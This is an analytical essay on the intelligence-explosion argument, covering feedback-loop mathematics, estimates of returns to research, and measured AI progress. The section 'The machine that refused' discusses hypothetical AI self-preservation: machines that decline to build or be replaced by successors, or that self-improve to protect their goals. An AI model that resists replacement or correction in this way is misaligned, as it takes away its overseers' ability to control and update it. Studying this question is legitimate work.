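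He drew on a study of research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and other economists. For decades, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. Bloom and his colleagues estimated that keeping up this rate took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. If machine design resembles chip design, each machine will need to be a much better researcher than its predecessor just to keep the gains from slowing.

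Thorstad also argued that large improvements in the underlying technology often lead to only modest improvements in what it can do. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power has added a roughly constant number of rating points. An exponential increase in computing power therefore produced only a linear increase in skill.

The chess example depends heavily on the choice of scale. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has 10 to 1 odds of winning, and a player rated 800 points above has 100 to 1 odds. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning against a fixed opponent. Showing that designers improve too slowly would require a measure of research ability rather than a chess rating.

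A better reply to the evidence about chips is that the researchers who designed them were human, and faster chips did not make them much more intelligent or numerous, whereas in Good's argument the machines themselves do the research. Between 1971 and 2014, the effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold, while the number itself rose more than a million-fold. If the number of researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors, the growing difficulty would have mattered little and progress would have sped up enormously.

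This does not show that AI research would behave the same way. A chip can't design a chip by itself, and improvements to AI software may get harder to find at a faster rate than improvements to chips did. But Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find is compatible with an explosion. Whether one happens depends largely on how fast the machines' research capacity rises compared with the difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists try to estimate this relationship as the returns to research.

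Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a related objection with a mathematical model. Hendrik Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, treats research as choosing which ideas to test. A fraction *r* of the available ideas are useful. A researcher picks the best useful idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so the chance that a test is worthwhile is

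β + (1 − β)*r*.

Suppose one idea in ten is useful. A brilliant researcher with β = 0.9 chooses well 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91% of the time, while an ordinary one with β = 0.1 does so 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of the time, so the brilliant researcher is 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as useful ideas become rarer, but it never exceeds 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 times. In Luuk's simulations of these two researchers, the advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times.

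Luuk is right that better choices can speed up research only so far, since nobody can choose better than perfectly and each idea still needs a test. But the ninefold limit depends on the β he gave the ordinary researcher. With β = 0.001 instead of 0.1, the limit would be 900-fold, and nobody has measured β for human scientists. The researchers in his simulations also never become more intelligent, so the model doesn't include the feedback that Good described. They can't add new ideas to the list or invent tests that need fewer resources, as good researchers do.

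In the model, slow tests delay even a researcher who always chooses the best useful idea. Such a researcher finished in about 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and in about 902 when each test took 100. Luuk therefore expects physical research to be slow, but accepts that purely digital work is less limited. AI research is mostly digital, although training a large model can still take months.

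### The machine that refused

Good inferred what would happen from what a machine could do, but a machine that can design its successor might not do it. In 1962 he worried about a selfish machine that did not want to replace itself, and in 1965 he returned to the problem with a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that even an egotistical machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

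The answer relies on making each change small, such as more memory one year and faster processors the next, so that the machine never faces a rival. But some improvements require starting again, and a machine that changes only gradually can't make them. Engineers could not turn a vacuum-tube computer into a microprocessor one part at a time. Developers usually can't move a trained network's weights into a network with a very different structure, so they train the new one from scratch, sometimes using the old one's outputs as training data. A selfish machine would miss these improvements, so its growth might stop well short of what an unselfish one could achieve.

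Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, later argued that most machines with goals would not be reluctant. In a talk that his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007), put online, he reasoned that a machine that improves itself becomes better able to reach its goals from then on, and that a sufficiently advanced machine would notice this and want to improve. Omohundro (2008) added that engineers could not easily prevent it. A machine built with a "revulsion" to changing its own code could get the same benefit by building improved versions of itself as separate machines, or by passing difficult calculations to external "assistants".

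On this account, Good's selfish machine is a special case. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems loses nothing when a better theorem-prover replaces it. A machine has a reason to refuse to be replaced only if it values its own survival for its own sake.

But the successor must also have the same goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib argued in 2024 that a machine would face the same problem people face when they build AI. If it doesn't know how to give a more intelligent machine the right goals, building one is dangerous to everything it cares about. Even an entirely unselfish machine could therefore refuse to build a successor. Its decision would depend on how well it could check the successor's goals, and progress on doing so could remove the obstacle.

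Neither Omohundro's argument nor Salib's clearly applies to today's language models, which don't have a single fixed goal to protect. They mostly do the work their developers assign, including work on later models.

### Research that feeds on itself

In his 1960 catalogue of arguments about intelligent machines, Paul Armer remarked that research using computers "will feed on itself". To some extent it already did, since engineers had started using computers to help design new ones in the 1950s. Today nobody could lay out the billions of transistors on a chip by hand. But for decades people decided what to build, and the computers worked out the details. AI companies now publish figures on how far their models have gone beyond working out details.

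In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Merging code means accepting it into the shared collection that a company's programs run on, so the figure excludes any of Claude's code that was discarded.

The figure is Anthropic's own count, and it measures who wrote the code, which is only one part of research. Claude does far more than write out other people's decisions, since it also chooses methods and finds errors, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much more. Some of this code presumably goes into training later versions of Claude, so the figure does suggest that models are not refusing on any large scale to help build their successors.

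A newer measure comes closer to showing who directs the research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The 26% covers work that Claude did under human supervision, and Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

A model might rate another model's work too generously, or overlook a person's contribution that left no written record, such as a conversation at lunch. But if the same rater had the same modest bias in both months, that bias could not make a flat trend look so steep. A change of rater between February and August could distort the comparison more. Anthropic's researchers could check the ratings by rating a random sample of the projects themselves, without seeing the model's ratings.

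On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research Acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

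Anthropic and OpenAI have strong commercial reasons to show rapid progress, and outsiders can't easily check figures about private work. The most useful independent evidence is smaller in scale. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers from them.

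The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, so the failure was not unique to Anthropic's model.

Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge work harshly when it answers their own question differently. Both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the pattern fits the companies' own descriptions, in which models do much of the work while people choose the questions. A program can check at once whether code runs. Judging whether an experiment answers an interesting question takes longer and is less certain, so it is harder to train a model to do it well. Good's argument requires machines that can make this judgment too.

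### Why a large share of the work is not a loop

Suppose people need 100 hours to make one improvement to an AI model, and AI learns to do 80 hours of that work instantly. People still need 20 hours, so improvements come at most five times as fast. A more intelligent model that does the same 80 hours of work doesn't speed this up further. For each gain to keep contributing to the next, the human part has to keep shrinking, from 20 hours to 10 to 5, or the models have to start making improvements that people could not have made.

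The share of projects that Claude leads can even rise without any change in what people do. Suppose a company's researchers complete 100 projects a month. Claude then becomes cheap enough that the company has it lead 35 more, which nobody had previously thought worth doing. Claude now leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26%, while the researchers work as before. The effect on progress depends on how useful the extra projects are.

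AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind described in May 2025, is a clear case of AI improving AI. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, and the system keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test. AlphaEvolve found a way to run one of the calculations used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The machine improved the process that produces machines like it, but people chose the calculation and wrote the test. A model that takes 1% less time to train is not necessarily better at finding the next saving, so this is only the single improvement that Good's premise guarantees without the premise Chalmers added.

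Critics have taken the absence of a self-improvement loop as evidence against an intelligence explosion. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis argued that no system had ever shown sustained self-improvement. In every experiment, he wrote, modest gains levelled off after a cycle or two, and people had defined what the system could change and what counted as success. He also found that no model had proposed and put into use a fundamentally new kind of AI system.

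The figures from 2026 show that models now do a much larger share of the work than he described. They don't refute his central claim, because people still choose the priorities and supervise the projects. But Good's argument concerns a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including this work. No such machine exists yet, so the lack of an explosion so far is weak evidence about what one would do.

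El Louadi also argued from cost. He estimated that yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to $250 billion in a few years, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. He reasoned that each improvement should become cheaper if models were really improving themselves. But yearly gains fell partly because scores were approaching the exam's maximum of 100%. After scores rise from 70% to 86%, for example, even a much better model can't add another 16 points.

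His reasoning about cost suggests a better way to look for a feedback loop than counting lines of code. Researchers could keep the number of people and the computing power fixed, and measure how much sooner the next improvement of the same size arrives because of the last model. If the wait keeps getting shorter under those conditions, the models are causing the acceleration.

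## How fast the growth would be

A loop in which each AI model helps to build the next could run for decades without looking like an explosion. Good's conclusion also requires the improvements to come quickly, and the early writers gave few reasons to expect this.

Turing gave no figure for how soon machines would overtake people. In his 1962 essay, Good defined "explosive" as far faster than any previous science. This set a minimum speed but did not require continued acceleration, so a science that jumped to twenty times its old pace and stayed there could meet the definition.

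Good came closest to describing a mechanism when he wrote that he expected future electronic components to work about a million times as fast as a neuron. He used this to suggest that he might have overestimated the cost of his machine, presumably because a few fast parts could do the work of many slow ones. If engineers instead used the speed to make the machine think faster, it could do a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds. It would still have to wait for slower processes, including most experiments.

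An editor's note at the end of the same essay was more cautious. Some scientific problems, it warned, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a long time to make progress on them. The example was psychical research, the study of telepathy and similar claims, where decades of work by good scientists had led to nothing decisive. (There is another possible explanation for that.)

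### The dated forecasts

Early researchers were more willing to predict when intelligent machines would arrive than how fast the machines would improve afterwards. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell published a forecast about chess in 1958, and Simon published a much broader one in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Brad Darrach's November 1970 article in *Life* attributed another forecast to Marvin Minsky.

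In 1972 Donald Michie, who had worked on German codes with Turing and Good and later ran a machine intelligence department in Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. He asked them, among other things, how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. He reported the poll in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie 1973). According to a later summary by AI Impacts, a project that collects such forecasts, almost everyone expected it to take at least 20 years, and the answers divided roughly between 20, 50 and more than 50 years.

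| Forecast | What was to happen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | A computer becomes world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, about 29 years late |
| Good, 1962 | Machines design better machines and science advances explosively, in 1978 | It did not happen |
| Good, 1965 | More probably than not, someone builds an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | Nobody did |
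| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do within twenty years | They could not by 1985 |
| Minsky, according to *Life*, 1970 | A machine has the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years | None did by 1978 |
| Michie's 67 researchers, 1972 | A machine reaches adult human intelligence in 20, 50 or more than 50 years | The 20-year answer was wrong, and no machine matched adults across the board by 2022 |

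*Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting that a machine would start to educate itself once it was as intelligent as an average person. It would reach the level of a genius within a few months, and a few months after that its powers would be incalculable. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him, so the forecast is poor evidence of what he believed. It is still one of the clearest early claims about how fast machine intelligence would grow to reach a large audience.

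Turing's forecast also gave too early a date. In 1950 he expected that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. No program could do this reliably in 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that when GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a human persona, interrogators judged it to be the real person in 73% of five-minute games.

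Part of the trouble, as Michie had noticed, was that forecasters judged a task's difficulty by how hard people found it. He did not consider the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon and back intelligent, because a few simple equations described everything in its world. He thought a trip to the tobacconist was harder, since the stairs might be blocked or the door locked. People are all grandmasters at that kind of task, he wrote, so they don't notice its difficulty.

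He also admitted that nobody had an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, so he collected opinions. His poll included a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk was negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

The missed dates don't refute the idea of an intelligence explosion, because they only predicted when it would start, and the machines that were supposed to start it didn't exist by then. But Good guessed the speed of growth in much the same way as he guessed 1978, so his record is a reason to want a better basis for estimating the speed.

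### A formula for feedback

A simple equation separates growth that fades from growth that explodes:

dI/dt = *k* · I^*p*

Here *I* is the capability of the best machine, and *dI/dt* is how fast it is rising. The constant *k* sets the pace at the start. The exponent *p* sets how much a more capable machine speeds up the next improvement. If *p* is 1, a machine twice as capable improves twice as fast. If *p* is 0.5, it improves only about 1.4 times as fast, and if *p* is 1.5, about 2.8 times as fast.

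Suppose capability starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year, so that in all three cases the machine initially improves at a rate of 50% a year.

| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1.66 years | 1.39 years | 1.17 years |
| Second doubling | 2.34 years | 1.39 years | 0.83 years |
| Third doubling | 3.31 years | 1.39 years | 0.59 years |
| Capability after 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
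| Capability after 3.9 years | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |

With *p* = 0.5, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the one before, so capability keeps rising but at a falling percentage rate. With *p* = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. With *p* = 1.5, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the last. These intervals add up to four years, so the formula gives infinite capability at year 4.

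After one year the three cases are still close, at 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78. Any real measure of machine intelligence is much too rough to distinguish these values with confidence, so an explosion could at first be mistaken for ordinary fast progress, and a fizzle for an explosion.

### Why the curve cannot reach infinity

A real system cannot follow the third curve to year 4. The twentieth doubling would have to take about 14 hours, and the thirtieth about 27 minutes. Someone or something has to think of each improvement, test it and usually train a new model, and all of this takes time.

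In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord includes this delay in the mathematics. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. The equation above assumes a generation time of zero, so that every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next, but in practice gains arrive in steps.

Suppose the machine in the third case improves once a year, and each step depends on its capability at the start of that year. Over six years, its capability rises from 1 to about 1.5, 2.4, 4.3, 8.8, 22 and 72. The yearly gains are 50%, 61%, 78%, 104%, 148% and 233%, so the growth is faster than any exponential. Capability never becomes infinite, though, because with a fixed generation time only finitely many steps fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount.

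Ord proved that the curve can reach infinity only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, as half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on fit into one year. The gains must also add up without limit, though each can be small. He considers the first condition very unlikely, because every kind of improvement takes some minimum time. By his estimate, a better procedure for the main stage of training takes months, while a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. Someone can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that alone soon stops helping.

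In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, imagined machines that do the research needed to double the speed of computers. If the first doubling took two years, the machines could then run twice as fast and finish the next in one year, then six months, then three. If the generation time kept halving, the speed would become infinite after four years. In this example every doubling takes the same amount of research, but chip research has become much harder over time.

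Ord thinks a real explosion might go through several phases. Human research first produces steady exponential growth. As machines take over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential and finally levels off near some ceiling. An infinite curve could still describe the second phase well, much as an exponential describes the growth of bacteria before they run out of food.

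None of this means the transition would be slow or safe. If machines sped up progress tenfold, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. That could meet Good's definition of explosive without the exotic mathematics.

### From the exponent to returns to research

The exponent *p* is hard to measure because nobody agrees on a scale for intelligence. Economists usually work with the efficiency of AI software instead, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power. They can then use a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

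dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, for example, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

With a fixed number of human researchers, A grows by a smaller and smaller percentage as ideas get harder to find. Full automation changes this, because the software is now the researcher. If it becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies of it, so L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L gives

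dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as the growth equation, with *p* = 1 + λ − β. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are greater than 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent *p* itself, which makes his figures easy to confuse with those of other writers.)

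The value of *r* determines whether growth accelerates but not how sharply. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, then *r* is 2 and *p* is 1.5, so each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, *r* is still 2, but *p* is only 1.25, and each doubling takes 84% as long as the last. More duplicated work, which means a lower λ, therefore makes growth accelerate less sharply even when *r* is the same.

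Ord points out that this models an explosion in labour rather than in intelligence. The software gets cheaper to run, so there is more of it, but it never becomes cleverer. Machines could also use their research to become more intelligent, and would presumably choose whichever mixture of the two helped most. He therefore treats the model as something of a lower bound.

### Estimates of the returns

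Researchers can estimate *r* before machines do any research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. The efficiency of image-recognition software, for example, doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If research effort had doubled every 12.6 months over the same period, *r* would be 12.6 ÷ 9 = 1.4.

The research group Epoch AI did a fuller version of this calculation, measuring effort by the number of people who published papers in each field. Eth and Davidson (2025) collected the results in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. The central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best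 allocation of resources), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

Their own best guess for AI software as a whole was about 1 to 4. This is higher than most of Epoch's figures because they adjusted upward for improvements made after a model's main training and for new abilities that a measure of efficiency misses. Each adjustment could double the estimate. Adjusting upward is reasonable, but the size of both adjustments is mostly judgement. Without these adjustments, the evidence is weaker, and the range for image recognition, the field they thought most relevant, includes values below 1.

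The number of authors is also a crude measure of research effort, because it leaves out how good the researchers were and how much computing power they had. If software improved partly because experiments kept getting bigger, the calculation overstates the gains that researchers could make with a fixed stock of computers.

Eth and Davidson also calculated how different values of *r* would affect the speed of growth. They assumed that the first doubling after full automation takes a month, and they ignored duplicated work. With *r* = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next ones take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. If this continued forever, all the doublings, including the first, would take about 81 days in total. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last.

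In the second case, growth slows down, but it could still be very fast for a while if it starts fast enough. Starting from a doubling time of one month, software would become about 30 times as capable in the first year, which is perhaps comparable to AI's yearly progress from software and hardware combined at the time they wrote. They expected full automation to bring a sudden increase in the number of researchers, because a company could run far more copies of the software than it has staff.

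*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a second Forethought paper from 2025, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimated the size of the speed-up. Davidson gave a probability of about 60% that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year after full automation, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten years. These figures are one researcher's judgements, made with the help of a model whose inputs are uncertain by large factors. They are still far more modest than a curve that reaches infinity, mainly because the model limits how good software can get.

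### The paper of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent recent statement. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to develop modern neural networks. It defines an explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition is close to Good's idea and doesn't involve infinity.

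Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of *r* ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues, who rely mainly on these estimates, calculated that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if *r* stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else held progress back.

In the worked example with *p* = 1.5, growth becomes ten times as fast after 3.6 years, when capability reaches 100. Their figure is shorter mainly because AI software already improves much faster than the 50% a year in the example. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the computing power needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. By this one narrow measure, AI software improved about 2.5-fold a year.

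The tenfold figure depends on both conditions. An estimate of *r* from past data reflects the ideas people have found so far, and *r* could drop as software approaches its limits. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and list several possible bottlenecks, including computing power for experiments and training time. They say the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

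The value of *r* can already be above 1 without an explosion being under way, because the condition *r* > 1 applies only once machines do all the research. Today human researchers do part of it, and their number doesn't double when the software does.

As a simplified calculation, suppose that human labour stays fixed and that doubling the AI labour multiplies total research labour by 2^*s*, where *s* is between 0 and 1. The exponent *p* becomes 1 + *s*λ − β, and growth accelerates only if *s* is greater than 1/*r*. That threshold is about 0.53 for an *r* of 1.9 and about 0.83 for an *r* of 1.2. So if the returns *r* are only slightly above 1, machines need to do nearly all the research work before growth accelerates. The share *s* measures how much the AI's work adds to research, so it can be much lower than the share of code that AI writes.

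### The measured pace

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of computer tasks and gives the same tasks to models. It then fits a curve to estimate each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). That is almost six doublings in 29 months, or about one every five months. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but only 89 days for models since 2024.

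The fall in doubling time from 196 days to 89 may not signal an explosion, although an explosion would produce such a fall. In 2024 developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, which could have sped up the trend once without any feedback from AI to research. Later estimates are also no faster, and in its June report on AI that builds itself, Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months. Because the methods differ, this doesn't prove that growth slowed, but it gives little sign that growth is still accelerating.

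METR also considers horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few long tasks, and it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A further acceleration in 2026 could therefore have happened without showing up in these figures.

Ord has a more basic objection to using time horizons as a measure of intelligence. If a model has a 99% chance of getting through each hour of a task without a fatal mistake, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 hours. At 99.9% hourly reliability, that length rises to 693 hours, and at 100% it is infinite. A model's horizon could therefore become infinite just because it stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, even if it still learned slowly or had no original ideas.

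Epoch's Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. The pace has been roughly steady since then. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra, 13 months later, scored 167, a rise of about 16 points a year.

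As with chess ratings, a steady rise in points means an exponential rise in the odds of success, here on a typical benchmark question. If capability is measured by those odds, this looks like *p* = 1 in the growth equation. An explosion would bend the line of points upwards.

Anthropic has looked for such a bend and reported no sustained twofold acceleration. Progress could be 50% faster without meeting that threshold. Still, Anthropic's models were taking on a rapidly growing share of its research over the same year, so a good deal of research can evidently be automated without a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

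### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI companies have been spending much more on computers every year, which would keep the index rising even without feedback. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, therefore asked whether AI progress would speed up if people, computers and every other outside input stayed fixed.

In their model, better software affects later progress in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI systems more capable, which helps them find it. They measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

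(direct effect of software on further improvement) + (effect of software on capability × effect of capability on further improvement) > 1.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, a 1% gain in software efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and a 1% gain in AI capability speeds up improvements by 0.5%. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, so progress gradually fades. If AI became more useful to researchers and the same capability gain sped up improvements by 0.75%, the total would be 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1.1, and progress would accelerate. The total has the same role as the exponent *p*, but it can change as AI takes over more of the work or runs into a bottleneck.

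Using Epoch's index, they calculated that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to sustain an acceleration. From companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimated that the actual gain has been around 9% a point since the launch of coding agents. They concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", but seem to be getting stronger.

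The gains compound, so the difference between 9% and 15% a point becomes large. Over 14 points, or about a year of progress at Epoch's rate, research would become 3.3 times as productive at 9% and about 7 times as productive at 15%. However, the 9% is an average over a period when the models improved a great deal, so the newest ones might contribute more.

The 9% could easily be too high, because engineers are not very good at judging how much AI speeds them up, and saving an engineer's time is not the same as speeding up research. The 15% depends on a model whose other inputs are also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They ask AI companies to publish how quickly their software becomes more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and computers, and what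 share of technical advances comes from AI.

Ord would add generation times to that list. He argues that even a reliable measurement, whether above or below the threshold, could not show whether an explosion will happen, because the feedback might later weaken or strengthen. Shorter generation times would be a different kind of warning, and a company could report them without settling how to measure intelligence. For example, it could publish that its training cycle had fallen from six months to three and then to six weeks.

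Faster AI research may not mean equally fast progress in everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to optimise AI software from the broad abilities that matter to the wider economy. A system could become extremely good at making training cheaper, because a program can score the result within hours, but improve much more slowly at running a hospital. The monthly medical advances Good described would require those broader abilities.

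## How intelligence passes from machine to machine

The last part of the early argument is that a better machine's gains would reach other machines. Isaac Newton's mathematical ability, by contrast, died with him, and everyone who has used his results since has had to spend years learning them. If machines had the same limitation, a better machine would help only the people who had access to it.

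At the end of his talk for *The '51 Society*, Turing gave two reasons to expect that thinking machines would soon surpass humans. There would be "no question of the machines dying", and they could converse with each other to sharpen their wits. He did not explain either point.

An earlier passage in the talk comes closer to how intelligence passes between machines today. Turing imagined a schoolmaster who teaches the machine and a mechanic who keeps it running. If the mechanic suspects a fault, he may restore the machine to an earlier saved state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there. Although Turing didn't mention it, the mechanic could presumably also load a saved state into a second machine of the same type, which would then need no schoolmaster.

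Turing also wanted the machine to make some of its choices at random. An experimenter could dictate, say, ten of these choices, each between two options, but Turing calculated that about one machine in 1,024 (2¹⁰) choosing at random would do as well by luck. Engineers could then copy the lucky machine's state into the other 1,023, whereas a human pupil's lucky education helps only that pupil.

The benefit that conversation would add is less clear. Machines with different experience can tell each other facts, but identical machines have no new facts to exchange, so they can only help each other reason. Samuel's checkers program improved by playing a copy of itself, but the rules of checkers determined who won, and a conversation often has no such rules for settling who is right.

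### Good's single machine

In his 1962 essay, Good wrote that it would be economical for machines to communicate so well that they acted as a single machine. Human committees can't do this because speech is too slow. A person speaking 150 words a minute needs about 11 hours to read a 100,000-word book aloud, while an ordinary network connection can carry the text in under a second. Good left the machines to work out how to communicate. He thought it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several" if the link between them was tight enough.

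Copies of a language model come closest to this during training. Developers run many copies of the model at once and give each a different batch of text. Each copy calculates how its weights should change to reduce its errors. The software then averages these changes and applies the average to every copy, so each one also learns from text that only the others processed. This works because the copies are identical at every step.

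In ordinary use, agents are like a very fast committee. They mostly exchange written messages, and each gets from the others only what they have put into words.

### Copying and running a model

Copying a trained model transfers everything that training has put into its weights. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each. A connection of 10 gigabits a second could send the whole model in about 13 minutes, whereas training it may have taken months.

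A copy of a model leaves out whatever the original has processed since training, such as a long conversation with a customer, unless someone copies that text as well. It also has all the original's faults, so if a model misreads a certain kind of contract, asking a second copy is a poor way to catch the mistake. If developers train one copy further in law and another in medicine, they can't reliably combine the two by averaging their weights, although this sometimes works when both have changed only a little.

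Storing a copy is cheap, but running one takes chips. In *Compute as People*, the commentator caseymilkweed estimated that half an hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, does about as much as one hour of expert human labour. The estimate covers only tasks that models can already do. It gives a simple formula:

work-hours produced per hour = number of chips ÷ chip-hours per work-hour

caseymilkweed took the world's stock at the end of 2024 to be 4 million H100 equivalents, so the answer is 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 million. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the stock has since grown to about 20 million, which would give 40 million. Chips can also run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time worker works 40, so the output would equal that of about 168 million full-time workers. caseymilkweed estimates that there are roughly a billion human knowledge workers.

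No one can use all those chips for this. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, for example, was using somewhat more than a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including what it used for research and training. Epoch's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* separately estimated the number at about 7 million, by comparing the amount of text that OpenAI's models could process in a day with the amount a person processes by reading, thinking and writing.

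All these figures depend heavily on how long a model reasons. If an hour of expert work took five chip-hours instead of half a chip-hour, the 20 million chips would produce 4 million hours of expert work each hour instead of 40 million. A new model that gets its extra ability by thinking for longer might therefore start out with few copies. Better software lets the same chips run more copies. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of its computing power. The forecast assumes large gains in efficiency before then.

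### Notes and lessons

Written notes are the easiest way to pass something on. If an agent discovers that a program's tests fail unless the database is already running, it can save that fact in a shared file. Models from any developer can use the note, but they must process it again in every new session. Notes can carry facts, instructions and, as the overworked agents' notes showed, attitudes. They work poorly for skills that the writer can't put into words.

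Developers can transfer a skill by training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. They call this distillation. In the simplest form, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. A richer form also uses the probabilities the teacher gave to other possible answers. If the teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at 90% and Sydney at 8%, the student learns both the right answer and the most likely wrong one.

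DeepSeek tried the simple form with R1, the successor to R1-Zero. It fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own reasoning. The fine-tuned model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition on which R1 scored 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead gave the same small model reward training like R1-Zero's, it scored only 47.0%. For this model, learning from a better reasoner worked much better than reward training alone.

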